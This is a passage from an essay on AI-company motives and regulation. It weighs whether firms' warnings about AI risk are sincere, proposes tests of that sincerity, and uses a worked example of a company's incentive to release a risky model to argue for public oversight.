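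The 90 per cent figure may be too high. SpaceX, which owns an AI business, went public in June, and according to Mills, no company before Anthropic had given such extreme warnings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites earlier research showing that companies often play down climate and cybersecurity risks in their filings until regulators demand more openness. If only half of non-believing companies would include the warning, the reader's estimate should move to about 66 per cent.

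A remark by one Anthropic employee is better evidence of belief than the prospectus, because a lawyer would not have asked him to make it a few weeks before a share sale. The State of AI quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

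### Telling the motives apart

All three explanations can be true of one company. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but an AI company may employ both. Researchers may join because they fear superintelligence. Without anyone lying, policy staff may then choose the researchers' most profitable ideas, and the press office may put the boldest sentence first.

Comparing cases in which one motive stays the same is more useful than relying on developers' declarations. OpenAI's forecasts changed much less than its requests between 2023 and 2025, so belief alone cannot explain the change. A new administration and a larger business are more likely explanations. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google did not all want the same things from the Action Plan. Each of them could have profited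 from lighter rules, so a general interest in avoiding regulation cannot explain those differences.

Mills reports that Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments however low demand turns out to be. The company evidently expects AI to become far more valuable. But the contracts are not evidence that it fears AI, because someone who thought AI was perfectly safe would sign them too.

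A change in which company leads would provide a better test, because limits on intelligence hurt the leader most, while an equal slowdown preserves its lead. Anthropic's support for pacing would be more convincing if it continued after the company fell behind, and OpenAI's support for limits on intelligence would be more convincing if it continued after the company regained the lead.

How a company lobbies on live bills is another test, because it risks little by making a proposal until that proposal might pass. Amodei has promised to support his five principles, so Anthropic's lobbyists should resist amendments that weaken them, even if the amendments would save the company money. Internal documents would also help, especially any that show executives using one forecast in public and another in their budgets. The lawsuits against AI companies may eventually produce some.

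### Wheeler's case for public oversight

Governments can regulate AI companies without first determining their motives. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) for ensuring that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. His argument is strong even if every executive is sincere, because a company does not bear all the harm its mistakes cause.

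Suppose a new Halden model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and a month's delay would remove the danger but cost Halden about $800 million in sales. Halden could pay at most $20 billion in compensation before it went bankrupt, so its expected loss from releasing the model now is $200 million. That is less than the cost of delay, which gives Halden a financial reason to release. The total expected damage is $2 billion, so a regulator acting for the public would make Halden wait. Halden's managers could fully believe their own warnings and still feel strong pressure to release the model. Anthropic acknowledged a similar tension in its prospectus, which warned that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

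Public regulators have interests of their own, and other groups can influence them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may want to use an AI regulator to protect their incomes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about a fast-moving technology turn for advice to the companies that dominate it. These are reasons to design the regulator carefully, but they count at least as much against self-regulation, because a company's own interests influence how it polices itself.

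Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, providing independent funding for AI research, tightening ethics and disclosure rules, and giving groups outside the industry better access to policymakers. The expertise is probably the most urgent, because a regulator without it would have to rely on the companies to assess how dangerous their own models are.
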